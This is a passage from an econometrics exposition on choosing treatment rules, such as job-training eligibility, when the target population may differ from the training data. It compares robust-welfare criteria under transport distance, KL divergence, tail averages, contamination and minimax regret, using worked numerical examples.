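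Expected sampling regret is then of order √(v · S*/n), where S* is the variance of the scores used to evaluate the best rule. Very large outcomes that almost never occur inflate M but have little effect on S*. But the guarantee is asymptotic, so it holds only once n is large enough, and the required n depends on features of the population that the analyst does not know. It also requires that treatment be independent of the potential outcomes given the characteristics, or that the analyst have a valid instrument, meaning a variable that influences treatment and affects outcomes only through treatment.

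### From sampling regret to robust welfare

By the formula for robust welfare, RW(τ) = f(W(τ; P)), where f(y) = max{y − ε, y_min}. This function never decreases, so τ* has the highest robust welfare in the class. It also never stretches a difference: if a ≥ b, then f(a) − f(b) ≤ a − b. Taking a as the welfare of τ* and b as that of τ̂ gives what Adjaho and Christensen state in their Remark 3.1:

RW(τ*) − RW(τ̂) ≤ W(τ*; P) − W(τ̂; P) = r

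The robust-welfare regret of the estimated rule is at most its sampling regret. The proof does not depend on how the analyst chose τ̂, so the bound applies to empirical welfare maximisation, its doubly robust version and any other method with a limit on r. The bound also holds at every ε, so the analyst can still choose a rule without specifying a radius.

Sampling regret and robust-welfare regret are equal as long as both rules stay above the floor. Near the floor, robust-welfare regret is smaller, but only because there is little welfare left to guarantee. In the two-group example, an agency that wrongly treats everyone because of its sample has a sampling regret of 1. Its robust-welfare regret is 1 at ε = 3, 0.5 at ε = 11.5 and 0 at ε = 12.

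If the characteristics of the target population differ in a known way, the same inequality holds for the reweighted criterion. Kitagawa and Tetenov's bound also keeps its rate, with a larger constant, if the density ratio has an upper limit.

### What the estimated rule guarantees in a target population

Robust-welfare regret compares the worst-case welfare of two rules, and the worst case may occur in a different population for each rule. An agency will probably care more about how the rules perform in the one population it ends up serving. Let Q be any population in the shift set.

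Welfare in Q is at least the robust welfare of τ̂, which is at least W(τ̂; P) − ε. Substituting the definition of r gives

W(τ̂; Q) ≥ W(τ*; P) − r − ε

The agency may also ask how much it loses by not knowing Q. Let τ_Q be the best rule in the class for Q. Compared with the training population, the welfare of τ_Q could be higher by ε and that of τ̂ lower by ε, which suggests a limit of r + 2ε. But the same radius has to pay for both changes. By the earlier argument about the best rule's lead, an outcome shift within the radius changes the difference in welfare between two rules by at most ε, so

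W(τ_Q; Q) − W(τ̂; Q) ≤ W(τ_Q; P) − W(τ̂; P) + ε ≤ r + ε

The last step holds because τ_Q cannot beat τ* in the training population.

In a rich class the regret can come close to this limit. For example, two threshold rules with slightly different thresholds can have almost the same welfare and treat only a few people differently. If outcomes have no upper bound, the shift set includes populations in which the entire shift affects only those people. Such populations may be far-fetched. A planner who wants to minimise the largest regret over the shift set has to solve a different problem from the maximin one.

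A made-up training programme shows how the three guarantees change with more data. The best rule in the class yields average earnings of $16,000 in the training population, and ε is $300. Expected sampling regret is $400 with 2,500 applicants and falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of applicants. The entries are averages over samples.

| Applicants in the sample | Limit on robust-welfare regret | Guaranteed earnings in any target population | Limit on regret in any target population |
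|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $400 | $15,300 | $700 |
| 10,000 | $200 | $15,500 | $500 |
| 40,000 | $100 | $15,600 | $400 |
| 1,000,000 | $20 | $15,680 | $320 |
| Unlimited | $0 | $15,700 | $300 |

Robust-welfare regret vanishes as the sample grows, but regret in a given target population may not. Opocher's summary of the theorem, that a rule keeps its regret guarantee under outcome shifts, is true only of robust-welfare regret. At 40,000 applicants, more data from the training population can raise guaranteed earnings by at most another $100, whereas evidence that outcomes can shift by only $150 would raise them by $150.

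### Choosing a value for ε

Adjaho and Christensen propose a radius of about 50 shillings for the Kenyan firms. They base it on the average profits of untreated firms, which drifted by 52 shillings over four years, but this drift is only a lower limit on the distance. Suppose that profits with and without training both fall by 52 for every firm. Each firm then moves by 104, twice the observed drift, although no treatment effect has changed. Every rule's welfare falls by 52, slightly more than a radius of 50 allows for.

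Records of individual untreated outcomes give a better lower limit on the radius, because they show rises and falls that cancel out in the average. An upper limit requires an assumption about the treated outcomes. If untreated outcomes move by m on average and treated ones at most k times as far, a radius of (1 + k)m is enough. For the Kenyan firms, m = 52 and k = 1 give a radius of 104.

If a trial follows both arms for several years, as the Kenyan one did, the analyst can measure drift among trained firms too. That drift combines changes in the economy with the fading effect of the training, and a newly trained firm would experience only the changes in the economy. Using it also assumes that outcomes will change no faster in future than they did during the trial.

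The agency cannot learn ε from the original sample, however large it is. The sample's distribution depends only on P, so the agency would see the same data whether the target population was identical to P or a thousand shillings away. Holding back part of the sample to test the rule does not help, because the held-back people also come from P. The test shows how well the rule does in P, which is information about r.

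An agency can instead calculate how large a shift it could tolerate. Adjaho and Christensen recommend plotting robust welfare against the radius. For Kenya they plot it from 0 to 100 shillings, and at a radius of 100 the average effect of training could be anywhere from 57 to 257 shillings. When only outcomes shift, the plot for each rule is a straight line down to the floor, so a single break-even radius gives the same information. The average effect for the Kenyan firms stays positive at any radius below 157 shillings. If the effect shrank by 13 shillings a year, the rate at which untreated profits drifted, it would disappear in about twelve years.

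## Other measures of outcome shift, and when they reorder rules

Every guarantee so far uses the same formula, in which a rule's robust welfare is either its welfare in the training population minus ε or the floor, whichever is higher. An agency that measures outcome shifts differently gets a different formula, and the best rule in the data may no longer have the best guarantee.

To find out whether it does, look for a function f that never decreases and satisfies

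RW(τ) = f(W(τ; P)) for every rule τ.

If such a function exists, the rule that maximises training welfare in any class also maximises robust welfare in that class. If two rules have the same training welfare but different robust welfare, no such function exists. Slightly raising the training welfare of the rule with lower robust welfare then makes it the better rule in the training data, but its robust welfare usually remains lower.

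Transport distance passes this test because lowering anyone's outcome by one unit adds the same amount to the distance. How much a rule's outcomes vary from person to person therefore doesn't matter, though it does under most other measures.

### Kullback–Leibler divergence

The best-known alternative compares how common each kind of person is in the two populations. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P is

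D(Q‖P) = E_Q[ log(dQ/dP) ]

The density ratio dQ/dP is how many times as common a combination of characteristics and outcomes is in Q as in P. The divergence is zero if the populations are identical, and infinite if Q contains combinations that never occur in P. It has no units. A fall in employment from 60% to 50%, for example, is a divergence of 0.02. The divergence does not measure how far outcomes move. If all wages are whole numbers of dollars and everyone gets a raise of one cent, the transport distance is tiny but the divergence is infinite.

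Blanchet, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits*, developed a way to choose rules under this measure, with examples such as a firm that enters a new market. Their shift set contains every population with D(Q‖P) ≤ δ. The limit applies to characteristics and outcomes jointly, so both can shift. If Y_τ is the received outcome under rule τ, the dual problem gives

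RW(τ) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_P[exp(−Y_τ/λ)] − λδ }

The exponential gives most weight to low outcomes, and more so as λ gets smaller. In the worst population, each person's weight is proportional to exp(−Y_τ/λ) at the best λ. People with bad outcomes become more common and people with good ones rarer, but no individual's outcome changes.

For a given λ, the best rule maximises the average of −exp(−Y_τ/λ). This is ordinary welfare maximisation applied to a concave function of the outcome, so an agency that guards against KL shifts chooses as a risk-averse planner would. Blanchet and colleagues compute the rule by alternating between finding the best rule for the current λ and the best λ for the current rule. This procedure can end at a local optimum.

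If received outcomes are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then E[exp(−Y_τ/λ)] = exp(−μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²)), and the expression in braces becomes

μ − σ²/(2λ) − λδ

It is largest at λ = σ/√(2δ), where each of the two subtractions equals half of σ√(2δ). Hence

RW = μ − σ√(2δ)

The test fails because the standard deviation now matters as well as the mean. For example, we can compare two rules at a radius of δ = 0.02, where √(2δ) = 0.2.

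| Rule | Mean | Standard deviation | Robust welfare, KL | Robust welfare, transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 − ε |
| B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 − ε |

Rule A is better in the training population and under transport distance, but B has the better KL guarantee once δ exceeds 0.0022, roughly the divergence between employment rates of 60% and 57%. At that radius, the average can fall by 0.4 under A but only 0.1 under B, because A's outcomes vary so much that a population with an average of 0.6 is still close to the original in KL divergence.

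For other distributions, robust welfare is approximately W − √(2δ · Var(Y_τ)) when the radius δ is small. Consistent with this variance penalty, the robust rules in simulations by Blanchet and colleagues chose low-variance treatments more often.

Learning such a rule from a sample is about as hard as ordinary welfare maximisation. For two treatments, Blanchet and colleagues show that robust-welfare regret is at most of order √(v/n), where v is again the VC dimension, and prove that no method achieves a better rate in n. The upper bound requires every possible outcome to have a minimum probability, or a minimum density if outcomes are continuous. The bound doubles when that minimum halves. Robust welfare depends heavily on low outcomes, and a sample contains little information about rare ones.

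### Divergence with fixed characteristics

A joint shift set can reorder rules even if nobody's outcomes or response to treatment change. In the two-group example, suppose everyone in a group has the group's average outcome. Treating everyone yields 14 in group 1 and 8 in group 2, an average of 11, while treating no one yields 10 in both. At δ = 0.02, the adversary can enlarge group 2 from 50% to 60% of the population, which lowers the welfare of treating everyone to 10.4. At δ = 0.057, it can enlarge group 2 to two-thirds of the population, and the two rules tie. Beyond that radius, treating no one has the better guarantee.

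An agency that knows the characteristics of its target population can rule such cases out. Wang and colleagues therefore call joint shift sets unnecessarily conservative. They cite the chain rule for KL divergence:

D(Q‖P) = D(Q_X‖P_X) + E_Q[ D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}) ]

The first term measures the shift in characteristics, and the second the average shift in outcomes given characteristics. Under a joint limit, the adversary may use up the whole radius on the first term. Wang and colleagues set that term to zero and limit the outcome shift separately at each value of the characteristics:

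RW(τ) = E_P[ inf { E_Q[Y_τ | X] : D(Q_{Y|X}‖P_{Y|X}) ≤ δ } ]

Every population in this set also belongs to the joint set with the same δ, so the guarantee is never lower than it is for the joint set. In the example, the guarantee for treating everyone stays at 11 at any radius because outcomes do not vary within the groups.

The ranking of rules can still change when outcomes vary within groups. If outcomes are normally distributed given the characteristics, each group's average falls by √(2δ) times the standard deviation under the treatment the group receives. If treatment changes averages but not the spread within each group, welfare falls by the same amount under every rule, so the rule that was optimal in training stays optimal. If treatment widens the spread, welfare falls more under rules that treat more people.

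The dual problem has a separate λ for each value of the characteristics. Wang and colleagues add a second variable to avoid the logarithm of a conditional average, which lets them estimate that variable and λ by minimising an average loss. At any given x, the solution depends only on the treatment that the rule assigns there, so they can solve the problem once for each treatment rather than for every rule, which would be impractical in a large class. They then combine the solutions with doubly robust scores like those of Athey and Wager.

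For two treatments and a large enough sample, the robust-welfare regret of the resulting rule is, with high probability, at most of order √(v/n). Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound: for every method there is a population in which expected regret is at least

(1/120) · √(v/(nκ))

where κ is the overlap. This bound requires δ ≤ 0.2, n ≥ v² and a class that is not too simple. An earlier method by Mu and colleagues also separated the two kinds of shift, but it worked only for characteristics with finitely many values, and its regret bound was larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n.

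### Transport distance within each group

Kido's transport set in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*, which has a separate limit at each value of the characteristics, also leads to a simple formula. Let m(x, a) be the average outcome of people with characteristics x under treatment a. Robust welfare is then

RW(τ) = E_P[ max{ m(X, τ(X)) − ε, y_min } ]

The ranking of rules can differ from the ranking under a limit on average movement only if outcomes have a floor. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, a floor of 0 and a radius of 0.2.

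| Rule | Group averages | Training welfare | Robust welfare, average limit | Robust welfare, limit in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| D | 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.375 |

Rule D overtakes C because D's first group has so little that it can lose only another 0.05, which is a strange reason to prefer a rule. In general, the formula favours rules that leave some groups close to the floor while others do well. A joint KL set tends to have the opposite effect, since it penalises differences between people.

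Kido shows that the training optimum stays optimal if either of two conditions holds. The first is that the rule class contains the best unrestricted rule, which gives each group the treatment with the higher average and so also the higher guarantee. The second is that every rule in the class leaves every group at least ε above the floor.

The radius also has a different meaning here, because it must cover the largest shift in any group. If outcomes shift by 10 in one group out of ten and do not shift in the others, a limit on the average shift needs a radius of 1, but a limit on the shift in each group needs a radius of 10.

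### Density ratios and the worst-off

Another way to limit a shift is to assume that no combination of characteristics and outcomes becomes more than 1/α times as common, so that dQ/dP ≤ 1/α for some α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.25, the limit is four times as common. The adversary makes the average as low as possible by giving the maximum weight, 1/α, to the people with the worst outcomes. Because the weights must average 1, a share α of the population gets this weight and everyone else gets zero. Robust welfare is therefore the average received outcome among the worst-off share α.

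Qi, Pang and Liu proposed choosing rules by this tail average in *On Robustness of Individualized Decision Rules* (2019). Fan and colleagues extended the approach to data in which the analyst must estimate the probability of treatment. They also describe the shift set differently, as every population that could make up at least a share α of the training population. The criterion thus protects an agency whose target population resembles some unrecorded subgroup of the people in the trial.

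Ranking rules by their tail averages reorders them in much the same way as KL divergence does. At α = 0.9, the tail averages of the normal rules A and B are 0.61 and 0.80, almost the same as their KL guarantees at δ = 0.02. Leaving out the best-off tenth of the population is therefore enough to reverse their order.

Fan and colleagues simulate a population in which a characteristic X is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treatment changes the average outcome by 3 − 5X, so treating people up to a threshold of X = 0.6 maximises welfare. But treatment also raises the outcome's standard deviation from 1 to 2 + 2X. The threshold that maximises the average outcome of the worst-off tenth works out at about 0.17. With that threshold, people at X = 0.3 go untreated, even though they would gain 1.5 on average, because treatment would also produce more very low outcomes.

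The tail average has a simple dual form:

RW(τ) = sup over c of { c + (1/α) · E_P[ min(Y_τ − c, 0) ] }

The best c is the outcome that separates the worst-off share α from everyone else. For a given c, the problem is again ordinary welfare maximisation with a transformed outcome, in which all outcomes above c count the same. But different rules leave different people worst off, so the best c depends on the rule. Fan and colleagues therefore choose the rule and c together. Their regret bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n for a fixed rule class, as do those for average welfare.

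### Contamination and yes-or-no outcomes

The order of rules also survives under some sets that have nothing to do with transport distance. Suppose that a share s of the target population consists of people about whom the agency knows nothing, while the rest are exactly like the training population:

Q = (1 − s)P + sR, with R arbitrary

This is called contamination in robust statistics. It reverses the relation in the tail-average set, where the target population is a part of the training population. If both treatments have the same floor, the worst possible newcomers all have the outcome y_min whatever the rule does with them, so

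RW(τ) = (1 − s) W(τ; P) + s · y_min

Robust welfare increases with training welfare, so it ranks rules in the same order. If newcomers make up a share s = 0.1 of the population and the floor is 0, the two best rules in the two-group example fall from 12 and 11 to 10.8 and 9.9. Robust-welfare regret is 1 − s times sampling regret. The ranking also holds if characteristics shift, because newcomers at the floor are equally badly off with and without treatment.

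The floor has to be the same for both treatments. If the agency subtracts a training cost of 1 from treated outcomes, a newcomer can end up at −1 with treatment but never below 0 without it. Suppose welfare in the training data is 10.05 if everyone is treated and 10 if no one is. With s = 0.1, the guarantee is 8.945 for treating everyone and 9 for treating no one, so the order reverses.

A more common case is a yes-or-no outcome, such as when Y is 1 for people who find a job and 0 for the rest. The rule that is optimal in the training data then stays optimal under every joint KL set. The same is true for the larger family of f-divergences, which replace the logarithm with another convex function of the density ratio.

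First, robust welfare depends only on the employment rate p under the rule. The adversary can give one weight to everyone with a job and another to everyone without one, because averaging the weights within each group leaves the reweighted employment rate unchanged and, by convexity, cannot raise the divergence.

Second, robust welfare cannot fall as p rises. Compare a rule under which 60% have jobs with one under which 50% do. Since only the rates matter, we can assume that everyone employed under the second rule is also employed under the first. Weighted employment is then at least as high under the first rule as under the second for any set of weights, including the weights that are worst for the first rule. So the second rule's robust welfare is no higher than the first's.

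The bound on regret changes, because f can be steeper here than under transport distance. At an employment rate of 90% and δ = 0.02, a shortfall of one percentage point in the training population lowers guaranteed employment by about 1.25 points.

The survival result also requires a joint limit. Suppose the population is split evenly between two groups, and 51% of each group find a job without training. With training, 90% of group 1 find a job, but only 10% of group 2 do.

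| Rule | Employment in training population | Guarantee, joint KL limit of 0.02 | Guarantee, KL limit of 0.02 in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 70.5% | 61% | 62% |
| Treat no one | 51% | 41% | 41% |
| Treat everyone | 50% | 40% | 44% |

If the agency must treat everyone or no one, the separate limits reverse the order of those two rules. A given divergence allows a smaller change in a rate near 0% or 100% than in one near 50%, so treating everyone loses less. The best unrestricted rule remains optimal, since a group with a higher employment rate also has a guarantee at least as high, but the best rule in a restricted class may not. This matters for one of the applications in Wang and colleagues, where the rules are decision trees and the outcome is whether unemployed people in France found work within six months.

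Subtracting the cost of treatment from a yes-or-no outcome removes the protection, even under a joint limit, because treated and untreated people then have different pairs of possible values. Blanchet and colleagues subtract such a cost in their study of voter turnout, where the reward is 1 for voting minus a cost that depends on the letter sent.

### Choosing a shift set

| Shift set | Robust welfare | When the training optimum is safe |
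|---|---|---|
| Transport distance, average limit, fixed characteristics | Training welfare minus ε, down to the floor | Always |
| Transport distance, limit in each group | Average over groups of the group mean minus ε, down to the floor | No floor within reach, or best unrestricted rule allowed |
| KL divergence, joint limit | Mean minus σ√(2δ) for normal outcomes | Yes-or-no outcomes; otherwise depends on the spread |
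| KL divergence, limit in each group | Average of the groups' guarantees | Yes-or-no outcomes with best unrestricted rule allowed; normal outcomes whose spread treatment does not change |
| Density ratio of at most 1/α | Average of the worst-off share α | Yes-or-no outcomes; otherwise depends on the lower tail |
| Contamination of a share s | (1 − s) times training welfare plus s times the floor | Always, if both treatments have the same floor |

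The main argument for transport distance is that it allows outcomes that never occurred in the data. A recession can push earnings below anything a trial recorded, and no divergence set with a finite radius contains such a population. Kido considers this a severe restriction on the use of divergences. Blanchet and colleagues concede that transport sets include more realistic scenarios, but found these sets harder to work with when characteristics also shift.

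Adjaho and Christensen add that their radius is easier to interpret, because it is the largest possible change in the average treatment effect. But a KL radius is also easy to interpret when outcomes are normal, because a radius of δ allows the average to fall by √(2δ) standard deviations. Analysts can estimate δ from past differences between places. Blanchet and colleagues repeatedly split the Michigan cities in their voting data into two sets and measured the divergence between them. About 90% of the estimates were below 0.2, and a divergence of 0.2 would allow the average of a normal outcome to fall by 0.63 standard deviations.

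Divergence sets have the advantage of accounting for risk. Under transport distance, a treatment with steady results and one that helps some people greatly and harms others lose the same ε. Whether the second should lose more depends on why outcomes shift. Suppose it works well for people with some unrecorded trait and badly for the rest. If the trait is rarer in the target population, that treatment will do worse there, while the steady one will hardly change. Blanchet and colleagues describe this kind of shift when they mention occupation and education, which differ between cities and are not recorded in their voting data. Density-ratio and KL sets describe such shifts well. Transport distance is better suited to changes that alter outcomes for the same people, such as a fall in wages or a new way of measuring the outcome.

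An agency that doesn't know which kind of shift to expect can compare the tail averages of its candidate rules at every α from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the tail average equals welfare. If the training optimum has the highest tail average at every α, it also has the highest average of every increasing concave function of the outcome, and therefore the best KL guarantee at every δ under a joint limit. The comparison is least reliable at small α, because few people are in the tail. In the job-training data, the worst-off 1% would be about 112 of the 11,204 applicants, and only those whose lottery result matches a rule can be used to estimate its tail average.

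## Worst-case regret, gains over the status quo, and randomised rules

The training optimum may not be the best choice if the planner counts only gains over the status quo or is willing to assign treatment by lottery. This is true even under the shift set of Proposition 3.1, which limits the average movement of outcomes to ε.

### Gains over the status quo

If a recession cuts everyone's earnings, with or without training, a training agency may feel that it should not have to answer for the loss. Such an agency cares about the welfare gain V(τ; Q), which compares a rule with treating no one in the same population. The lowest gain in the shift set is the robust welfare gain:

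RWG(τ) = inf { V(τ; Q) : Q in the shift set }

Treating no one has a gain of zero in every population, so its robust gain is zero too. For every rule that treats someone, Proposition 3.2 of Adjaho and Christensen gives, when outcomes have no upper or lower limit,

RWG(τ) = V(τ; P) − ε

The worst population differs from the one for robust welfare. Lowering the outcomes of untreated people no longer helps the adversary, because it lowers the welfare of treating no one by the same amount. The adversary must therefore use the whole radius ε on the people the rule treats. If they make up a share s of the population, their gain from treatment falls by ε/s on average, through lower outcomes with treatment or higher outcomes without it.

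Every rule that treats someone therefore loses ε, so the ranking among these rules does not change. Treating no one loses nothing, so it has the best guarantee once ε exceeds the largest gain in the class. In Kitagawa and Tetenov's job-training data, the best linear score gained an estimated $712 per applicant after costs. If the radius were $800, an agency choosing among linear scores by robust gain would train nobody.

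The result depends on what the agency takes as its status quo. The guarantees below are for the two-group example with ε = 3.

| Rule | Welfare in training population | Robust welfare | Robust gain over treating no one | Robust gain over treating everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 12 | 9 | −1 | −2 |
| Treat everyone | 11 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| Treat no one | 10 | 7 | 0 | −4 |
| Treat group 2 only | 9 | 6 | −4 | −5 |

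At this radius the status quo ranks first, whether that means treating everyone or no one. Two agencies with the same data, one that already trains everyone and one that trains no one, would each keep their current policy.

A second kind of reversal can occur when outcomes have both a lowest and a highest possible value. A treated person can then lose at most y_max − y_min, and the formula becomes

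RWG(τ) = max{ V(τ; P) − ε, −s · (y_max − y_min) }

Suppose that outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and that ε = 0.2. Treating everyone has a gain of 0.10 in the training population and a robust gain of −0.10. Another rule treats only 5% of people and has a training gain of 0.04. Its gain cannot fall below −0.05 because it treats so few people. It therefore has the better guarantee, even if treating no one is not an option.

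In Remark 3.1 of the June 2023 version of their paper, Adjaho and Christensen stated that any rule with the highest gain in the training population also has the highest robust gain. The latest version limits this claim to rules that treat someone. In that version, the regret bound for bounded outcomes carries over only for welfare, not gains.

### Welfare and gains under hidden confounding

The choice between welfare and gains also matters when the uncertainty is about the training population itself. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study observational data in which people with some unrecorded trait, such as motivation, may be more likely both to enrol and to do well. They assume that such traits change a person's odds of treatment by at most a factor of Λ, compared with the odds for everyone with the same recorded characteristics. If Λ = 1,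 there is no hidden confounding.

For people with characteristics x, the data then confine the average treated outcome to a range from m₁⁻(x) to m₁⁺(x), and the average untreated outcome to a range from m₀⁻(x) to m₀⁺(x). If the agency may use any rule, the two criteria lead to these decisions:

- Worst-case welfare: treat if m₁⁻(x) > m₀⁻(x).
- Worst-case gain: treat if m₁⁻(x) > m₀⁺(x).

The second condition is stricter, since the worst case under treatment must be better than the best case without it. An example with Λ = 2 shows how far apart the two conditions can be. For people whose treated outcome was not recorded, the lowest possible average of that outcome is a weighted average of the recorded treated outcomes, in which the lowest third count double and the rest count half. If recorded outcomes are spread evenly within 6 units of their mean, this is 2 below the mean. The same holds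 for untreated outcomes, and in both cases the highest possible average is 2 above the mean.

| Share treated in the data | Recorded averages, treated and untreated | Range for treated average | Range for untreated average | Worst-case welfare | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 and 10 | 10 to 12 | 9 to 11 | Treat | Do not treat |
| 90% | 9.5 and 10 | 9.3 to 9.7 | 8.2 to 11.8 | Treat | Do not treat |

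In the second row, worst-case welfare favours treatment even though treated people did worse. Few people went untreated, so the data do less to rule out bad outcomes without treatment. The criterion tends to favour whatever most people already received.

In Jin and colleagues' application to the job-training study, treatment means taking part in training, which applicants partly chose for themselves. Ordinary welfare maximisation treats nearly everyone. As Λ grows, the robust rules become more selective and favour people with more schooling but lower prior earnings. In data on Head Start, an American preschool programme, ordinary welfare maximisation enrols no children, while the robust method gives priority to children with poorer families and less educated mothers. Apart from estimation error, only maximising worst-case welfare can produce this change in the Head Start rule. A rule's worst-case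 gain is never higher than its gain at Λ = 1, so if no rule has a positive gain at Λ = 1, enrolling no one still maximises worst-case gain.

### Treatment by lottery

A randomised rule treats a person who has characteristics x with probability τ(x), which can be anything from 0 to 1. Lowering that person's treated outcome by one unit reduces welfare by τ(x), and lowering the untreated outcome by one unit reduces it by 1 − τ(x). The adversary does best to lower the outcome that the person is more likely to receive, and to concentrate on people whose treatment is closest to certain. If outcomes have no lower limit,

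RW(τ) = W(τ; P) − ε · sup over x of max{ τ(x), 1 − τ(x) }

The last factor is 1 for a deterministic rule, which gives Proposition 3.1 again, and one half for a coin flip. Suppose welfare in the training population is 1.0 if everyone is treated and 0.8 if no one is, and ε = 0.5. Treating everyone has a robust welfare of 0.5. The coin flip yields 0.9 in training and loses only 0.25, so its robust welfare is 0.65.

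The coin flip beats treating everyone whenever ε exceeds the average treatment effect, here 0.2. But everyone has to take part in the lottery, because if the rule assigns even a small group's treatment with certainty, the adversary can use the whole radius on that group and the rule loses the full ε. Under Kido's separate limit for each group, the loss depends on the average of max{τ(X), 1 − τ(X)} rather than its largest value, so a lottery for only some people also helps.

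The lottery has an advantage because the transport distance adds the changes in the two outcomes. To hurt both the winners and the losers of a coin flip, an adversary has to lower both outcomes, and both reductions count towards the distance. If only the larger change counted, the adversary could lower both outcomes by ε within a distance of ε. Every rule would then lose exactly ε, and treating everyone would be best again. The order-2 distance lies between these two cases. Under it, a coin flip loses about 0.71ε, which leaves 0.55 in the example, still slightly more than 0.5.

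The right cost depends on what causes the shift. A recession that reduces earnings with and without training seems odd to count twice, since it is a single event. The larger of the two changes describes it better, so the lottery offers no protection. The sum makes more sense when the two outcomes change for unrelated reasons.

### Worst-case regret

In symbols, the worst-case regret of a rule is

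WR(τ) = sup over Q of { max over τ′ of W(τ′; Q) − W(τ; Q) }

If the rules are deterministic and outcomes are unbounded, the training optimum also has the lowest worst-case regret. The adversary can shift the welfare difference between two rules by up to ε by changing only the outcomes of people whom the rules treat differently. The training optimum's worst-case regret is therefore ε minus its lead over the second-best rule, or zero if the lead is larger than ε. The worst-case regret of any other rule is ε plus its shortfall in the training population. In the two-group example, with ε = 3, "group 1 only" has a worst-case regret of 2, and the other three rules have 4, 5 and 6.

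Limits on outcomes can overturn this result when the radius ε is large. Suppose three threshold rules treat 40%, 50% and 60% of people, and yield employment rates of 50%, 49% and 49% in the training data. The first and third rules treat a fifth of the population differently, so one can beat the other by up to 20 percentage points. The middle rule differs from each of them for a tenth of the population, so it can fall short by at most 10 points. At ε = 0.3, the middle rule has the lowest worst-case regret. At ε = 0.05, the first rule, which is the training optimum, has a worst-case regret of 4 points, compared with 6 for the middle rule.

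Allowing lotteries changes the answer more often. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, considers a planner who cannot tell the members of a population apart and may treat any share of them. Let Δ be the average treatment effect in the training population. By Proposition 2.1, the effect in the target population can be anywhere from Δ − ε to Δ + ε. If the planner treats a share a, there are two ways to go wrong:

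- The effect is Δ + ε, and the planner regrets leaving people untreated. Regret is (1 − a)(Δ + ε).
- The effect is Δ − ε, which is negative if ε > Δ, and the planner regrets treating people. Regret is a(ε − Δ).

Raising a reduces the first and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This gives

a = (Δ + ε) / (2ε)

when ε is larger than the absolute value of Δ. If ε is smaller, the sign of the effect is certain and the planner should treat everyone or no one. In Manski's general formula, the share is the most that treatment could gain, divided by the sum of the most it could gain and the most it could lose.

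With Δ = 1 and ε = 2, the planner should treat three quarters of the population. If average welfare without treatment is 10 and welfare cannot fall to its floor, the options compare as follows.

| Share treated | Welfare in training population | Robust welfare | Robust gain | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| One half | 10.5 | 9.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Three quarters | 10.75 | 9.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 |
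| All | 11 | 9 | −1 | 1 |

Each of the four criteria selects a different row, although the data and the shift set are the same. If a movement were measured by the larger of the two changes, there would be no reason to flip a coin, but diversifying would still limit regret. The effect could then range from −3 to 5, and the share that minimises worst-case regret would be five eighths.

### Experiments of limited validity

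Manski's formula takes Δ as known. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, studied how a planner should choose a treatment using an imprecise estimate from an experiment whose result may not hold in the population to be treated. As *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* (2021) restates the problem, the experiment estimates an effect θ₁, and the effect in that population lies between aθ₁ − b and aθ₁ + b, within outer limits of −1 and 1. With a = 1, b = ε and no outer limits, this is the range in Proposition 2.1.

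Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, give an explicit solution for a policy maker who uses estimates from trials in other countries. With a single trial whose estimate Δ̂ is normally distributed with standard error σ, the solution has two cases.

- If ε ≤ √(π/2) · σ, or about 1.25σ, treat everyone when Δ̂ is at least zero and no one otherwise.
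- If ε is larger, treat a share Φ(Δ̂/σ̃), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ̃ = √(2ε²/π − σ²). This is the rule that Stoye proposed.

The rule that is best in the data can remain optimal even when randomised rules are allowed, provided the shift is small enough relative to the sampling error. With a standard error of $400, the cutoff for the shift is about $500.

The hardest case for the planner is a true effect of zero in the trial population. The target effect can then be anywhere from −ε to ε, and a planner who treats half the people on average has an expected regret of up to ε/2. If the trial effect is slightly above zero and the estimate is very precise, a planner who follows the estimate's sign will almost certainly treat everyone. The target effect could still be close to −ε, so regret could be close to ε. With an imprecise estimate, the planner is less likely to treat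 everyone because the sign is often wrong. Sampling error therefore randomises the decision, and when it is large enough the planner does not need to randomise deliberately.

Above the cutoff, the lowest achievable worst-case expected regret is ε/2 however precise the estimate is. A larger trial does not reduce it.

Montiel Olea and colleagues also prove that Stoye's rule is not the only solution above the cutoff. A linear rule with the same worst-case regret treats a share (Δ̂ + ρ)/(2ρ) of the population, limited to between 0 and 1, where ρ is slightly smaller than ε if the estimate is precise. Every mixture of the two rules is also optimal. With ε = 2 and σ = 0.5, both treat about three quarters of the population when the estimate is 1. When the estimate is 2.5, the linear rule treats everyone and Stoye's treats 95%. Montiel Olea and colleagues prefer the linear rule because it randomises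 least often within a natural class of optimal rules. It uses a lottery only if the range from Δ̂ − ε to Δ̂ + ε contains zero, and it approaches Manski's share as σ shrinks.

Even the case for a deterministic rule at small ε depends on averaging regret over samples. *Treatment Choice, Mean Square Regret and Partial Identification* (2023) squares regret before averaging, which penalises rules that occasionally produce large regret. The optimal rule is then fractional however small ε is, and the share treated is a logistic function of a constant times the estimate divided by its standard error.

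### Maximin or minimax regret

Critics since Savage (1951) have called maximin too pessimistic, and Montiel Olea and colleagues prove a strong version of this criticism. Under a mild condition, a planner who maximises worst-case expected welfare can do no better than keep the status quo, whatever the trial shows. This is because the worst case is taken over all possible effects, including harmful ones, and any chance of using a harmful treatment lowers expected welfare. If outcomes under both options can be arbitrarily bad, every rule is typically maximin optimal, so the criterion gives no guidance.

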